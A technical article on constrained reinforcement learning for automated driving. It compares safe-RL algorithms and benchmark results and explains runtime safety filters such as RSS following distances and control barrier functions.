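If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discounted cost at $\gamma = 0.99$ cannot exceed 100, even for a car that tailgates constantly. With a budget of 25, the bound passes 100 once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.054, so the theorem guarantees nothing if the new policy adds more than about a twentieth of an unsafe step in even one state. To guarantee that the policy exceeds its budget by at most one discounted unsafe step, $\epsilon$ would have to be below about 0.0007, and braking a fraction later behind that lorry could easily change the expected cost by more.

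An assessor cannot measure $\epsilon$, because it is a maximum over every possible state, including states that no test has reached. The theorem also assumes an exact solution and exact averages, while real training has approximations, noisy batches and recovery steps. Achiam and colleagues derived a stricter update that would keep every policy within budget if the first one was, but they didn't use it because its steps could be too small when the discount factor is close to 1. The bound is a good reason to make small updates, but an assessor can't derive a number for a safety case from "near-satisfaction at every step".

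CPO did better in experiments than its bound guarantees. On simulated robots that had to run in a circle or collect objects, it kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. With a primal-dual method that used the same trust region, the cost spiked while a four-legged robot learned to run. In most of these tests, however, CPO limited a stricter cost, which added the estimated probability of entering an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps to the original cost, and the learning curves for those tests plot this stricter cost. Achiam and colleagues found that the added safety margin almost completely made up for CPO's approximation errors.

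### What the later methods change

Projection methods split each update into two steps. Projection-based constrained policy optimisation (PCPO) first takes the best step for reward, then moves to the nearest policy with an acceptable predicted cost. In the two-weight example, the reward step is (0.085, 0.113). The projection sets its first component to zero, leaving (0, 0.113), which is a shorter step than CPO's. Constrained update projection (CUP) also improves the policy and then projects it, but it uses ordinary gradient steps and so avoids calculations with the large matrix $H$.

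First-order constrained optimisation in policy space (FOCOPS) calculates the ideal action probabilities and then trains the network to match them. The ideal probabilities are proportional to $\pi_k(a\mid s)\,e^{(A_R - \lambda A_C)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ controls the size of the change. For the merging manoeuvre with a combined advantage of −1.4, a $\tau$ of 1.5 multiplies the probability by 0.39 before rescaling. FOCOPS adjusts the multiplier $\lambda$ gradually from the measured excess, so $\lambda$ can again lag behind the cost.

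Penalised proximal policy optimisation (P3O) subtracts the penalty $w\max(0, J_C - d)$, which is zero unless the predicted cost $J_C$ exceeds the budget $d$. The penalty is exact, meaning that a large enough finite weight $w$ gives the same solution as the constraint. In the traffic that rewards tailgating, the pushy car-following policy scores $150 - 175w$ and the moderate one still scores 95. Any weight above about 0.31 therefore selects the moderate policy, which no ordinary penalty weight could do. Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) warn in *CSPO* that the large weights P3O relies on can amplify errors in the estimated gradients.

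Interior-point policy optimisation (IPO) adds a log barrier, $\frac1t\log(d - J_C)$, to the objective. With $t = 1$ and a cost limit of $d = 25$, the marginal penalty per unsafe step is 0.1 at a cost of 15, 1 at a cost of 24 and 10 at a cost of 24.9. The logarithm is undefined once the cost reaches the limit, so training has to start from a policy whose cost is below it. Noisy estimates can still cause the policy to exceed the limit. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, IPO's average cost was above the limit on eight of nine tasks.

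Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) takes a step to increase reward if the estimated cost is within budget, and otherwise takes a step to reduce cost. It uses no multiplier or penalty weight. In the one-number example, if each update changed the cost by one unsafe step, the cost would alternate between 25 and 26. This oscillation can't grow over many rounds, but whether the last policy is within budget still depends on when training stops.

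Constraint-sensitive policy optimisation (CSPO), which Belouadah and colleagues presented in 2026, keeps the learned multiplier and adds an immediate correction while the policy is over budget. The effective price is

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(0,\,J_C - d)}{\lVert\nabla J_C\rVert^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is a setting between 0 and 1. Suppose the cost is 10 over budget. If it changes by 5 for each unit of movement in the weights, the budget is 2 units away, and if it changes by only 0.5, the budget is 20 units away. CSPO scales its correction to this distance, so it corrects gently where the cost is steep and strongly where it is flat. In effect, this is the proportional term of a PID controller with a self-adjusting gain. The method needs accurate cost gradients, which Belouadah and colleagues acknowledge may be hard to get when unsafe events are sparse.

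### How the families compare

CPO did poorly in the first large test. In 2019 Ray and colleagues, including CPO co-inventor Joshua Achiam, trained five algorithms on 18 Safety Gym tasks, with three random seeds per task. They measured how far each algorithm's final cost exceeded the limit, as a fraction of the excess under ordinary PPO. CPO averaged 0.593, compared with 0.026 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.018 for a Lagrangian version of TRPO, the trust-region method that CPO extends. CPO earned 78% of PPO's reward, while the two Lagrangian methods earned only 24% and 33%, but Ray and colleagues rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. They had not expected CPO to perform this badly. A likely cause is that its approximations often produced infeasible updates.

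Belouadah and colleagues compared 12 algorithms on nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 25. On the four navigation tasks, CPO's costs ranged from 25.0 to 33.3 and PPO-Lagrangian's from 22.0 to 26.8. CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks, but Belouadah and colleagues invented it and chose a different $\alpha$ for each family of tasks. On one running task, FOCOPS also stayed within the limit and scored 2,871 points to CSPO's 2,008. These figures are averages over five seeds and the last 100 rounds of training.

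Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, ran a broader comparison, though without CPO. They tested seven safe reinforcement learning methods and ordinary PPO on eight simulated robot tasks at three difficulty levels, for a total of 24 settings. Each training run lasted 500 million steps, and most experiments used ten seeds. They evaluated the final policy over 128 fresh episodes and counted a method as safe in a setting if its mean cost was below 25.

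| Method | Settings within budget | Settings with the highest reward within budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 96% | 2 |
| FOCOPS | 83% | 6 |
| PPO with a PID multiplier | 79% | 1 |
| P3O | 71% | 8 |
| CRPO | 58% | 3 |
| PPO with cost subtracted from reward | 50% | 1 |
| PPO with the remaining budget as an input (Sauté) | 25% | 1 |
| Ordinary PPO | 12% | 2 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that no method dominates. They call P3O and FOCOPS the strongest overall because of their rewards, yet P3O exceeded the budget in seven of the 24 settings. For an assessor who puts the limit first, the old PPO-Lagrangian method did best, although it often earned little reward. The percentages are calculated over settings, not networks, so a method could pass even if some of its ten trained networks failed.

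Rankings like these can depend on details unrelated to safety. On one task, PPO-Lagrangian, PPO with a PID multiplier and P3O earned rewards between 25 and 34 with PPO's clipping setting $\epsilon$ at 0.3, and about 81 with it at 0.1, which put them ahead of FOCOPS. *KFCPO* (2025), which tests a newer relative of CPO, leaves P3O out of its main performance comparison because P3O's learning was unstable. Rankings are also less reliable with few seeds. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval for a method's score extended about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds and 22% with five.

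Most of these figures are mean costs. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) instead reports violation rates, which its method kept low on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks.

In the main CRAX comparison, the robots received numerical descriptions of their surroundings. When Tomilin and colleagues gave four of the methods, including ordinary PPO, only camera images, none learned a useful policy on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, the constrained methods earned less reward than with numerical input and didn't reliably stay within budget.

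## What constrained training has achieved in driving tests

Driving tests add difficulties that most robot benchmarks lack, because other road users react to the car and the policy must follow several rules at once. In several of these tests, training with limits has balanced safety and progress better than training with fixed penalty weights. But the trained policies have often failed to meet the limits, sometimes even on scenarios from the training pool.

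### Scoring plans against each other

Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, applied limits to a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text as input. They trained it to write out a planned path for the next four seconds. The network has three billion weights, and training a critic of similar size would take a lot of computation, so they built their method on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues proposed in 2024 and which needs no critic.

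For each scene, GRPO samples a group of plans from the current policy, 16 in this case. It scores every plan and compares the score with the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $R_i$ is the score of plan $i$, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. If four plans score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, their advantages are 1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A clipped update like the one in PPO then makes the better plans more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the network from before reinforcement learning.

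Constrained GRPO adds a Lagrange multiplier for each rule. As in the work of Roy and colleagues on game characters, every cost is 0 or 1, each budget is a share (here of plans, such as 1%), and the multipliers and the reward weight add up to 1.

### How normalising can distort the multipliers

The obvious way to combine GRPO with multipliers is to merge the reward and the costs into one score, $S_i = \lambda_R R_i - \sum_k \lambda_k C_{k,i}$, and then normalise that score within the group. Girgis and colleagues show that this changes the weights. Let $Z$ stand for a reward or cost that has been normalised on its own. The advantage then works out as

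$$A_i = \frac{\lambda_R\,\sigma_R}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \frac{\lambda_k\,\sigma_k}{\sigma_S}\,Z_{k,i},$$

so the influence of each rule depends on its multiplier and also on how much the plans in the group happen to differ on that rule.

Suppose that 8 of the 16 plans leave the road and one causes a collision. The standard deviation of the cost is then 0.5 for leaving the road and 0.24 for collisions. If training has raised the multiplier to 0.5 for collisions and 0.3 for leaving the road, multiplying each by its standard deviation gives effective weights in the ratio 0.12 for collisions to 0.15 for leaving the road. Leaving the road now counts for more than colliding, although collisions have the larger multiplier.

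The distortion is worst when all 16 plans have the same costs. The merged scores then differ only through the reward, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels $\lambda_R$, so the reward has its full influence whether its weight is 0.9 or 0.01. This happens when every plan obeys the rules, and also when every plan leaves the road. When every plan leaves the road, the update pushes the policy towards a higher reward at full strength and gives it no signal about staying on the road.

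The remedy is to normalise the reward and each cost separately before combining them as $\lambda_R Z_{R,i} - \sum_k \lambda_k Z_{k,i}$. A reward weight of 0.01 then gives the reward very little influence in every scene.

Normalisation makes the cost of each collision depend on how many plans collide. If one of 16 plans collides, its normalised cost is 3.9, but if eight collide, each has a normalised cost of 1. The multiplier therefore no longer sets a fixed penalty per collision, and Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not exactly preserve the original Lagrangian. The budget still refers to the share of plans that break the rule, because the multiplier update uses that share without normalising it.

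The distortion can make a policy too cautious or not cautious enough. In a small grid world with a 1% limit on stepping into lava, merging first cut violations almost to zero while the multipliers were still small, and the policy did worse at reaching its goal. On the driving task, the same procedure enforced a rule too weakly.

### Three limits on NAVSIM

NAVSIM-v2 is a driving benchmark built from recorded scenes. The network first learned to imitate human driving on about 92,000 of these scenes, then trained with reinforcement learning on a further 11,000. During reinforcement learning, at least 99% of plans had to meet each of three limits: avoid at-fault collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct driving direction. The reward was a weighted average of progress, time to collision, comfort and lane keeping.

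Girgis and colleagues tested the result on Navhard, a selection of difficult scenes. Stage 1 has 450 real scenes, in which a simulated car follows the four-second plan without replanning while other vehicles react to it. Stage 2 has 5,462 synthetic scenes that start from a poor position or heading, so the planner has to recover. The overall score is the product of the pass-or-fail safety results and an average of the other measures, so one safety failure gives a score of zero for the scene. The first three columns of results in the table are from stage 1.

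| Training | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | Overall, stage 1 | Overall, stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 95.3% | 78.9% | 0.836 | 0.651 | 0.444 |
| GRPO, hand-tuned fixed weights | 93.2% | 76.5% | 0.890 | 0.623 | 0.385 |
| Constrained GRPO, merged first | 95.5% | 88.7% | 0.868 | 0.743 | 0.436 |
| Constrained GRPO, normalised first | 95.7% | 92.8% | 0.796 | 0.774 | 0.516 |
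| PPO-Lagrangian | 98.6% | 89.1% | 0.721 | 0.737 | 0.536 |

With separate normalisation, the share of stage 1 scenes in which the car left the drivable area fell from 21.1% to 7.2%, or from about 95 scenes to 32, while progress fell only slightly. The limit allowed 1%, so the final rate was still about seven times too high. At-fault collisions also stayed well above 1%, occurring in about two fewer scenes out of 450 than with imitation alone. Compliance with driving direction was 98.9%, and the difference from the target is too small to matter in a sample of this size. The policy met the drivable-area limit for part of its training, so the harder test scenes probably account for much of the shortfall.

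When the method merged reward and costs first, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum of 1, leaving the reward a weight near zero. Compliance still stayed below 99% throughout training, and progress kept increasing for much of it. The cancellation described above would produce this pattern. An assessor who saw only the multiplier would have concluded that staying on the road had absolute priority.

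PPO-Lagrangian, with the same three limits, avoided more collisions in both stages and had the best stage 2 score of the learned planners. But it was the slowest to make progress, and it needed a second network of three billion weights as its critic. Neither method is clearly better, though someone approving a vehicle might well prefer PPO-Lagrangian for its fewer collisions, despite its lower stage 1 score.

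All four GRPO runs with fixed weights scored worse in stage 1 than the network trained only to imitate people. That favours learned multipliers, but Girgis and colleagues tried just two sets of weights, one equal and one tuned by hand, and a proper search might have found better ones. Using the overall score itself as the reward gave 0.612 in stage 1, which they attribute to any single violation removing the learning signal. The published results don't include the spread between repeated driving runs, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

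A conventional rule-based planner, which had privileged information about each scene, scored 0.834 in stage 1 and 0.687 in stage 2. Constrained training improved the learned planner considerably, but not to that level.

### A budget of 25 on MetaDrive

In *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) trained 18 networks with PPO-Lagrangian in the MetaDrive simulator. The study's strength is its repeated runs. Its easy, medium and hard settings have progressively denser traffic and larger maps. The cost counts a collision only when it happens, and the budget was 25 per episode of up to 1,000 steps. They tested each final network on 50 episodes, with no randomness in its actions.

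| Setting | Networks trained | Mean cost, end of training | Mean cost in tests | Test episodes over 25 | Test episodes over 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 30.2 | 81.0 | 18.0% | 14.0% |
| Medium | 5 | 39.7 | 176.4 | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 40.9 | 149.8 | 39.2% | 31.6% |

Most episodes stayed under the budget of 25, but the budget applies to the mean cost, which was three to seven times that. Only one of the 18 networks had a mean test cost within the budget. On the easy setting, the episodes over budget must have cost at least 336 on average to produce a mean of 81. A collision does not end an episode in this set-up, so a car stuck against an obstacle can probably keep accumulating cost until time runs out.

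The mean cost was already over budget at the end of training, and it rose to between about three and four times that level in the tests. Unfamiliar roads cannot explain the rise, because the test scenarios came from the same pool of 10,000 as the training scenarios. Training used random traffic and some randomness in the car's actions, while the tests used fixed traffic and deterministic actions. Tetteh and Fleming did not measure how much each change contributed, but the gap shows that costs logged in training can be far below those in tests.

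Longer training might have brought PPO-Lagrangian's costs down. Each run lasted one million steps, which allowed only 50 multiplier updates, whereas Spoor and colleagues used 35 million steps on their robot tasks. The multiplier also started close to zero and rose slowly. In two runs on the hard setting, the first-round cost exceeded the budget by 45 and by 150, yet both multipliers rose from 0.001 to 0.036, because the optimiser takes a first step of the same size whatever the excess. Even so, a developer could set a cost limit of 25 in this widely used software and end up with a policy whose cost averages 150.

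On the hard setting, ten networks that differed only in their random seed had violation rates from 16% to 72%, so the pooled rate of 39.2% is a poor estimate of any single network's rate.

### Adding warnings from an image model

Tetteh and Fleming also tried to add the early warning that a collision-only cost lacks. They used CLIP, an existing model that measures how well a picture matches a sentence. Every fourth step, CLIP compared an overhead image of the traffic with four reassuring sentences and four alarming ones, such as "the car is about to crash into another vehicle". A match with the reassuring sentences earned a small extra reward, which was larger when the two groups of scores were further apart. They used the average match with the alarming sentences in the multiplier update.

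On the hard setting, the share of episodes with a cost over 100 fell from 31.6% to 19.4% (95% confidence interval for the reduction, 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points). The share hardly changed on the medium setting, from 26.0% to 28.0%, and more than doubled on the easy setting, from 14.0% to 32.7%. None of the 18 networks trained this way had a mean test cost within the budget.

Tetteh and Fleming also have an unusually good check on the improvement. They trained five more networks to test a different adjustment, but it turned out not to have been applied, so these were repeats of the original training. On the hard setting, the repeats exceeded a cost of 100 in 27.6% of episodes, compared with 19.4% for the original set. With the repeats alone, the improvement over plain PPO-Lagrangian would have been 4 percentage points instead of 12. The two sets also differed by about 7 points on both the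 easy and medium settings.

Some of the improvement may also have come from cars that hardly drove. On the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with the image model had no cost and almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it.

The warnings themselves had no measurable effect. The multiplier update averages the alarm scores over a round of 20,000 steps, which would discard the timing of even a perfect collision detector's warnings. In a racing task, the extra term was equivalent to tightening the budget by about 0.001 unsafe steps. Tetteh and Fleming also checked the scores 1 to 40 steps before each contact in that task, and none rose as a collision approached. They did not run this check on MetaDrive, so the cause of the improvement there is unknown.

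### Low cost from driving very little

The racing task is FormulaOne, from the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. A car has 40 seconds to follow a walled track through seven goals. Level 0 has no loose barriers, and touching a wall there adds no cost. Levels 1 and 2 each have 200 barriers, and level 2 concentrates them around the goals. The cost budget was again 25. Tetteh and Fleming trained three networks per level with each of three methods that limit policy updates, and averaged the cost over the last five rounds of training.

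| Method | Mean cost, level 1 | Mean cost, level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 45.1 | 27.6 |
| CUP | 46.9 | 33.0 |
| P3O | 133.0 | 58.7 |

All nine networks exceeded the budget on level 1. On level 2, one network from each method stayed within it. PPO-Lagrangian and CPO also averaged more than 25 on both levels in the main comparison, so the problem affected more than one family of methods.

The policies that did meet the budget were useless for driving. In 1,000 test episodes on level 2, covering ordinary PPO, CPO and several versions of PPO-Lagrangian, no car reached even the first goal. Cars trained with ordinary PPO travelled furthest, an average of 5.7 distance units, with a mean cost of 342. Those trained with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that used image-based rewards travelled 2.3 units, with a mean cost of 16. Across the six methods, average cost and distance travelled had a correlation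 of 0.98.

Differences in distance travelled do not fully explain the differences in cost. PPO's cost was about 60 per unit of distance, compared with 7 for the image-based version, although cars that go further on level 2 also meet more closely packed barriers. Four of the methods travelled almost equally far, yet their costs differed by a factor of 2.5. The comparison is hard to interpret when no policy can do the task, so a developer who reports a low cost should also report completed journeys and distance covered.

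Small changes in training procedure greatly affected these figures. Tetteh and Fleming trained two versions of PPO-Lagrangian that differed in the number of policy updates per round, the starting multiplier and the seeds. The mean test cost was 10.7 for one version and 108.6 for the other. Their image-based method looked safer than one version and more dangerous than the other. An algorithm's name is therefore not enough to identify how a network was trained.

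In another case, a run had stopped early and saved only its initial, untrained network. That network had a mean cost of 308, while the two trained networks in its group had 27 and 16. Tetteh and Fleming noticed the error and excluded the network, which would have raised the group's average from about 22 to 117. An assessor likewise has to confirm that the file under test is the file that goes into the car.

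Training to a stricter cost limit than the one required did little to reduce cost here, though it is a sensible precaution. With cost limits of 15, 25 and 35, PPO-Lagrangian with an image-based reward had mean costs of 42.5, 43.8 and 46.5 over the last ten rounds. The limits of 15 and 35 had only one run each, so the exact differences mean little. But a developer who needed a cost of 25 and trained to 15 to leave a margin would still have ended up well above both.

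### Traffic rules and physical machines

The limits in these simulators are mostly benchmark settings. Traffic law is a more natural source of limits, because an assessor can look up the rule and judge whether the cost represents it fairly. *Learning to Obey Traffic Rules Using Constrained Policy Optimization* (Wang, Pillmayer and Althoff, 2022) uses traffic rules as the constraints and takes its traffic from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. Recorded traffic has realistic speeds and gaps, but a recorded driver cannot brake or move over in response to a policy that behaves differently from the original car, unless the simulator adds a model of such reactions.

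*CRLLK* (2025) treats lane keeping as a constrained problem, so training finds the weights of the competing objectives and engineers do not have to retune them for each scenario. It includes a demonstration on a physical vehicle. This is good evidence that the policy can run on real hardware, but estimating how often it would break a limit takes many measured journeys.

Some systems use a constrained policy as one of several components. *Risk-Aware Decision-Making for Autonomous Overtaking* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines proposed actions for motorway overtaking from a policy trained with a Lagrange multiplier, a memory of the previous plan and a rule-based driver. A learned model of the traffic then predicts the consequences, and the planner discards sequences whose predicted cost is too high. If the best plans differ widely, the system relies more on the rule-based driver. This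 is a reasonable design, but a good safety record for the whole system would not show that the trained policy stays within its own budget.

For vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements, the evidence so far comes from robot arms. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains one of these models with the same separate normalisation as Constrained GRPO. Training takes place inside a video model that predicts what the arm's camera would see, so dangerous mistakes damage nothing. On simulated tasks with obstacles close to the target, the trained policy's collision-free success rate was 8.25 percentage points higher than that of the best alternative. It also had the best average results on five tasks with a real arm.

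The cost budget in *SafeDojo* would be difficult to use in a safety case. A separate network predicts the probability of contact at each step, and the cost of an attempt is the average prediction over its 16 riskiest steps. The budget limits the mean cost to 0.2. A mean of 0.2 could come from a predicted risk of 20% in every attempt, or from near-certain contact in one attempt out of five. These costs are based on the network's predictions inside a video model, so an assessor would need separate evidence of how well the predictions match real contacts.

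No company that sells or operates automated vehicles appears to have published an account of using constrained reinforcement learning in a deployed vehicle, though some may use it without saying so. Assessors therefore have no public example in which they could compare the cost budget from training with the same cost measured in ordinary traffic.

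## Enforcing limits while the car drives

Most of the methods described so far stop enforcing the budget when training ends. The network in the car is frozen, so no multiplier rises when the car follows too closely. Developers can restore a limit by giving the policy a running count of the cost it has used on the current journey, though the policy may not respond to it. They can also add a safety filter, a separate component that checks each action the network outputs and replaces any that fail before a command reaches the brakes.

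### Policies that observe the budget they have left

An ordinary car-following policy behaves the same way whether it has already been too close for 24 steps on this journey or for none. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add one more input, the remaining budget $z$. It starts at $d$, and after a step with cost $c_t$ it becomes

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d.$$

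Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), this is the running allowance that Wachi and colleagues describe. After 20 unsafe steps under a budget of 25, the policy observes $z = 5$. The policy receives its ordinary reward while $z$ is at least zero and a large fixed penalty at every step once $z$ is negative. Because the budget is now part of the environment, any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy without a multiplier.

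With an infinite penalty, the best policy would never exceed the budget on any journey. Real training needs a finite penalty, and Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that this solves the strict problem only approximately. Training may also fail to find the best policy. When Tomilin and colleagues tested this method, it exceeded the budget in most settings.

Discounting causes another problem. Dividing by $\gamma = 0.99$ makes the allowance grow by about 1% on every safe step. Starting from 25, it reaches 100 after about 138 safe steps, and an unsafe step then leaves it at $(100 - 1)/0.99 = 100$. A car that keeps its distance for the first 14 seconds can therefore tailgate for the rest of the journey without using up its allowance.

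The extra input makes the limit adjustable. Sootla and colleagues start training episodes with randomly chosen budgets, which gives one policy for a range of limits. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also trains one policy for many cost limits, including limits that never occurred in training. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) aims to reduce violations during training by varying the starting budget. An operator with such a policy could lower the limit from 25 to 10 in fog without retraining. An assessor would then have to test the car's behaviour at each permitted setting and check that the car measures its unsafe steps correctly.

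### From proposed action to replacement

A safety filter goes through the same sequence at every step:

1. The network proposes an action, such as accelerating at 1 m/s².
2. The filter predicts what the action would lead to and checks the result against a rule.
3. If the action passes, the car carries it out unchanged. If it fails, the filter substitutes an action that passes, usually the closest one.
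4. If no action passes, the car carries out a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a standstill in its lane.

Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, explains that filtering actions while the car drives is easier than verifying the network in advance, because the filter has to check only the car's current situation rather than every situation it could meet. Both methods need a model of the car and its surroundings, and a definition of safety that a computer can evaluate. That definition is hard to write, and one that is too crude may leave standing still as the only permitted action at a busy junction.

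When the network chooses from a short list of actions, the filter can check every action and remove the unsafe ones before the network chooses. Researchers call such a filter a shield, and the list of permitted actions a mask. Suppose the network would accelerate with probability 0.5, hold its speed with probability 0.3 and brake with probability 0.2. If the shield removes acceleration, the probability of holding speed rises to 0.6 and that of braking to 0.4.

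A shield can also act after the network has chosen an action. Zoon (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Shielding for Autonomous Vehicles*, built two such shields. One predicts the next state and checks whether it is safe. The other permits only actions within a range around the action of a simple policy already considered safe. No collisions occurred with either shield in the CARLA driving simulator, during or after training, but the tests covered only a straight road, with and without other vehicles.

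Acceleration and steering can take any value within a range, so there is no list to check, and the filter usually corrects the network's choice afterwards. A learned safety layer does this with a second network, which estimates how the next cost depends on the action:

$$c(s,a) \approx c_{\text{prev}} + g(s)^{\top}a.$$

Here $c_{\text{prev}}$ is the previous cost and $g(s)$ is the second network's output. The layer then finds the closest action whose predicted cost is within the limit. If the predicted cost is $0.3 + 0.2a$ and the limit is 0.4, a proposed acceleration of 2 m/s² has a predicted cost of 0.7, so the layer reduces the acceleration to 0.5 m/s².

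A learned safety layer needs no hand-written model of traffic, but its corrections are only as good as its learned estimate. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* reports that 22.5% of episodes with such a layer ended in a collision or traffic violation in simulated junction tests, compared with 21.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the poor result to the layer's straight-line approximation.

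### The RSS following distance

A filter for car-following needs a rule for the minimum gap to the car ahead. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed one in 2017 as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formulas for safe driving. Their rule sets the gap so that the following car can stop in time if the driver ahead suddenly brakes as hard as possible.

Let the following car travel at $v_r$ and the lead car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the following car spends its response time $\rho$ accelerating at its maximum rate $a$, covering $v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2$ and reaching a speed of $v_r + a\rho$. It then brakes at no less than $b_{\min}$ and needs a further $(v_r + a\rho)^2/(2b_{\min})$ to stop. The lead car, braking at no more than $b_{\max}$, travels at least $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$ before it stops. The required gap is the difference between the two stopping distances,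 or zero if the difference is negative:

$$d_{\text{RSS}} = \max\left(0,\ v_r\rho + \frac{a\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right).$$

Suppose both cars are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and the following car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time. It can brake at 4 m/s² or more, and the lead car at 8 m/s² or less. Then

$$d_{\text{RSS}} = 10 + 0.25 + \frac{21^2}{8} - \frac{20^2}{16} = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 - 25 \approx 40.4\ \text{m}.$$

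At this speed, 40.4 metres is almost exactly a two-second gap. Suppose the gap is 40.6 metres and the network outputs an acceleration of 1 m/s². After a tenth of a second the car would be doing 20.1 m/s, for which the rule requires about 41 metres, so the filter rejects the action, though it would let the car hold its speed.

The answer depends heavily on the assumed braking:

| Following car brakes at no less than | Lead car brakes at no more than | Required gap |
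|---|---|---|
| 3 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 22.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 12.8 m |
| 4 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 32.0 m |
| 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45.4 m |

A developer who assumes that the car can always brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4 nearly halves the gap, and the car still complies with the formula. On a wet road with worn tyres, 6 m/s² may be too optimistic. "The car keeps the RSS distance" is therefore a checkable claim only if the safety case also gives the assumed values and evidence for them. (The standard IEEE 2846 deals with assumptions of this kind.)

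Large gaps also cause problems in dense traffic. Other drivers will move into a gap of 40 metres, and each one leaves the car too close to the vehicle ahead again.

### Control barrier functions

A rule that acts only once the gap is too small can make the car brake late and hard. Control barrier functions make the filter act gradually. The designer chooses a function $h(x)$ of the state that is positive when the car has safety margin to spare, zero at the edge and negative beyond it. The filter accepts an action $u$ only if

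$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\gamma\,h(x),$$

where $\gamma$ is now a positive setting, not a discount factor. With $\gamma = 3$ per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink at up to 30 m/s, a margin of 1 metre at up to 3 m/s, and a margin of zero not at all. A car that starts with a positive margin and always satisfies the condition therefore never crosses the edge.

Wang (2022), in *Ensuring Safety of Learning-Based Motion Planners Using Control Barrier Functions*, built a filter of this kind for motorway driving. At each step it solves a small optimisation,

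$$\min_u\ \tfrac12\lVert u - u_{\text{RL}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad Au \le b,$$

which finds the permitted action closest to the network's proposal $u_{\text{RL}}$. Each row of $A$ and $b$ expresses one limit, such as the distance to another vehicle, the road edge, the speed limit or the grip of the tyres. This is a quadratic program, a type of problem that standard software solves quickly.

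For car-following, Wang's margin is the gap minus the difference between the two cars' braking distances, $h = \text{gap} - (v^2 - v_{\text{lead}}^2)/(2a)$, where $a$ is the maximum braking of both cars. If the lead car brakes as hard as it can, the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\gamma h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $a = 8$ m/s², $v = 20$ m/s and Wang's setting of $\gamma = 3$, the car may accelerate at up to 4 m/s² when the margin is 10 metres. When the margin is 4 metres, it must brake at 3.2 m/s² or more, so if the network outputs a command to accelerate, the filter replaces it with braking at 3.2 m/s². At zero margin, the car must brake as hard as it can.

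When both cars travel at the same speed, the braking distances cancel and the margin equals the whole gap. The formula then lets the car hold 20 m/s at a distance of 6.7 metres, a third of a second of travel, compared with 40.4 metres in the RSS example. Wang assumed an instant response and equal brakes, and under the same assumptions the RSS distance at equal speeds is zero. Both filters prevent collisions under their own assumptions, so an assessor learns little from the phrase "provably safe" without knowing those assumptions.

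Sometimes no action satisfies every limit, typically after another driver cuts in illegally. Wang's filter first relaxes the limit for the vehicle behind, so the car may come closer to it than the safe distance but must still avoid hitting it. If that is not enough, the filter lowers $\gamma$ for the limits already broken, which gives the car more time to restore its margin. The optimisation still balances a quick recovery against staying close to the network's proposal.

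### Keeping a verified way out

Barrier functions are hard to design for junctions, where paths cross and the danger depends on who arrives first. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Invariably Safe Braking Sets*, Krasowski, Zhang and Althoff of the Technical University of Munich instead check that every action leaves the car a safe way to stop. Their network chooses from 63 combinations of lane change, turning direction and acceleration. The filter extends each sensible combination into a 0.4-second path followed by a fail-safe manoeuvre. The car either brakes at 8 m/s² until it stops, or accelerates out of the junction before braking.

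For a car holding 10 m/s, the path checked for each action covers 4 metres of normal driving and 6.25 metres of emergency braking. The filter uses reachability analysis to compare this path with every place that other vehicles could reach in the same time, given limits on their acceleration. If the whole path stays clear, the network may choose the action. If no action passes, the car follows the fail-safe manoeuvre attached to its previous action.

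The guarantee requires the car to start with a way to stop that the filter has verified. At each later decision, the car either takes a new action that also has a verified stop or carries out the stop verified earlier. Another vehicle can still hit the stopped car from behind, but Krasowski and colleagues count only collisions that their own car causes.

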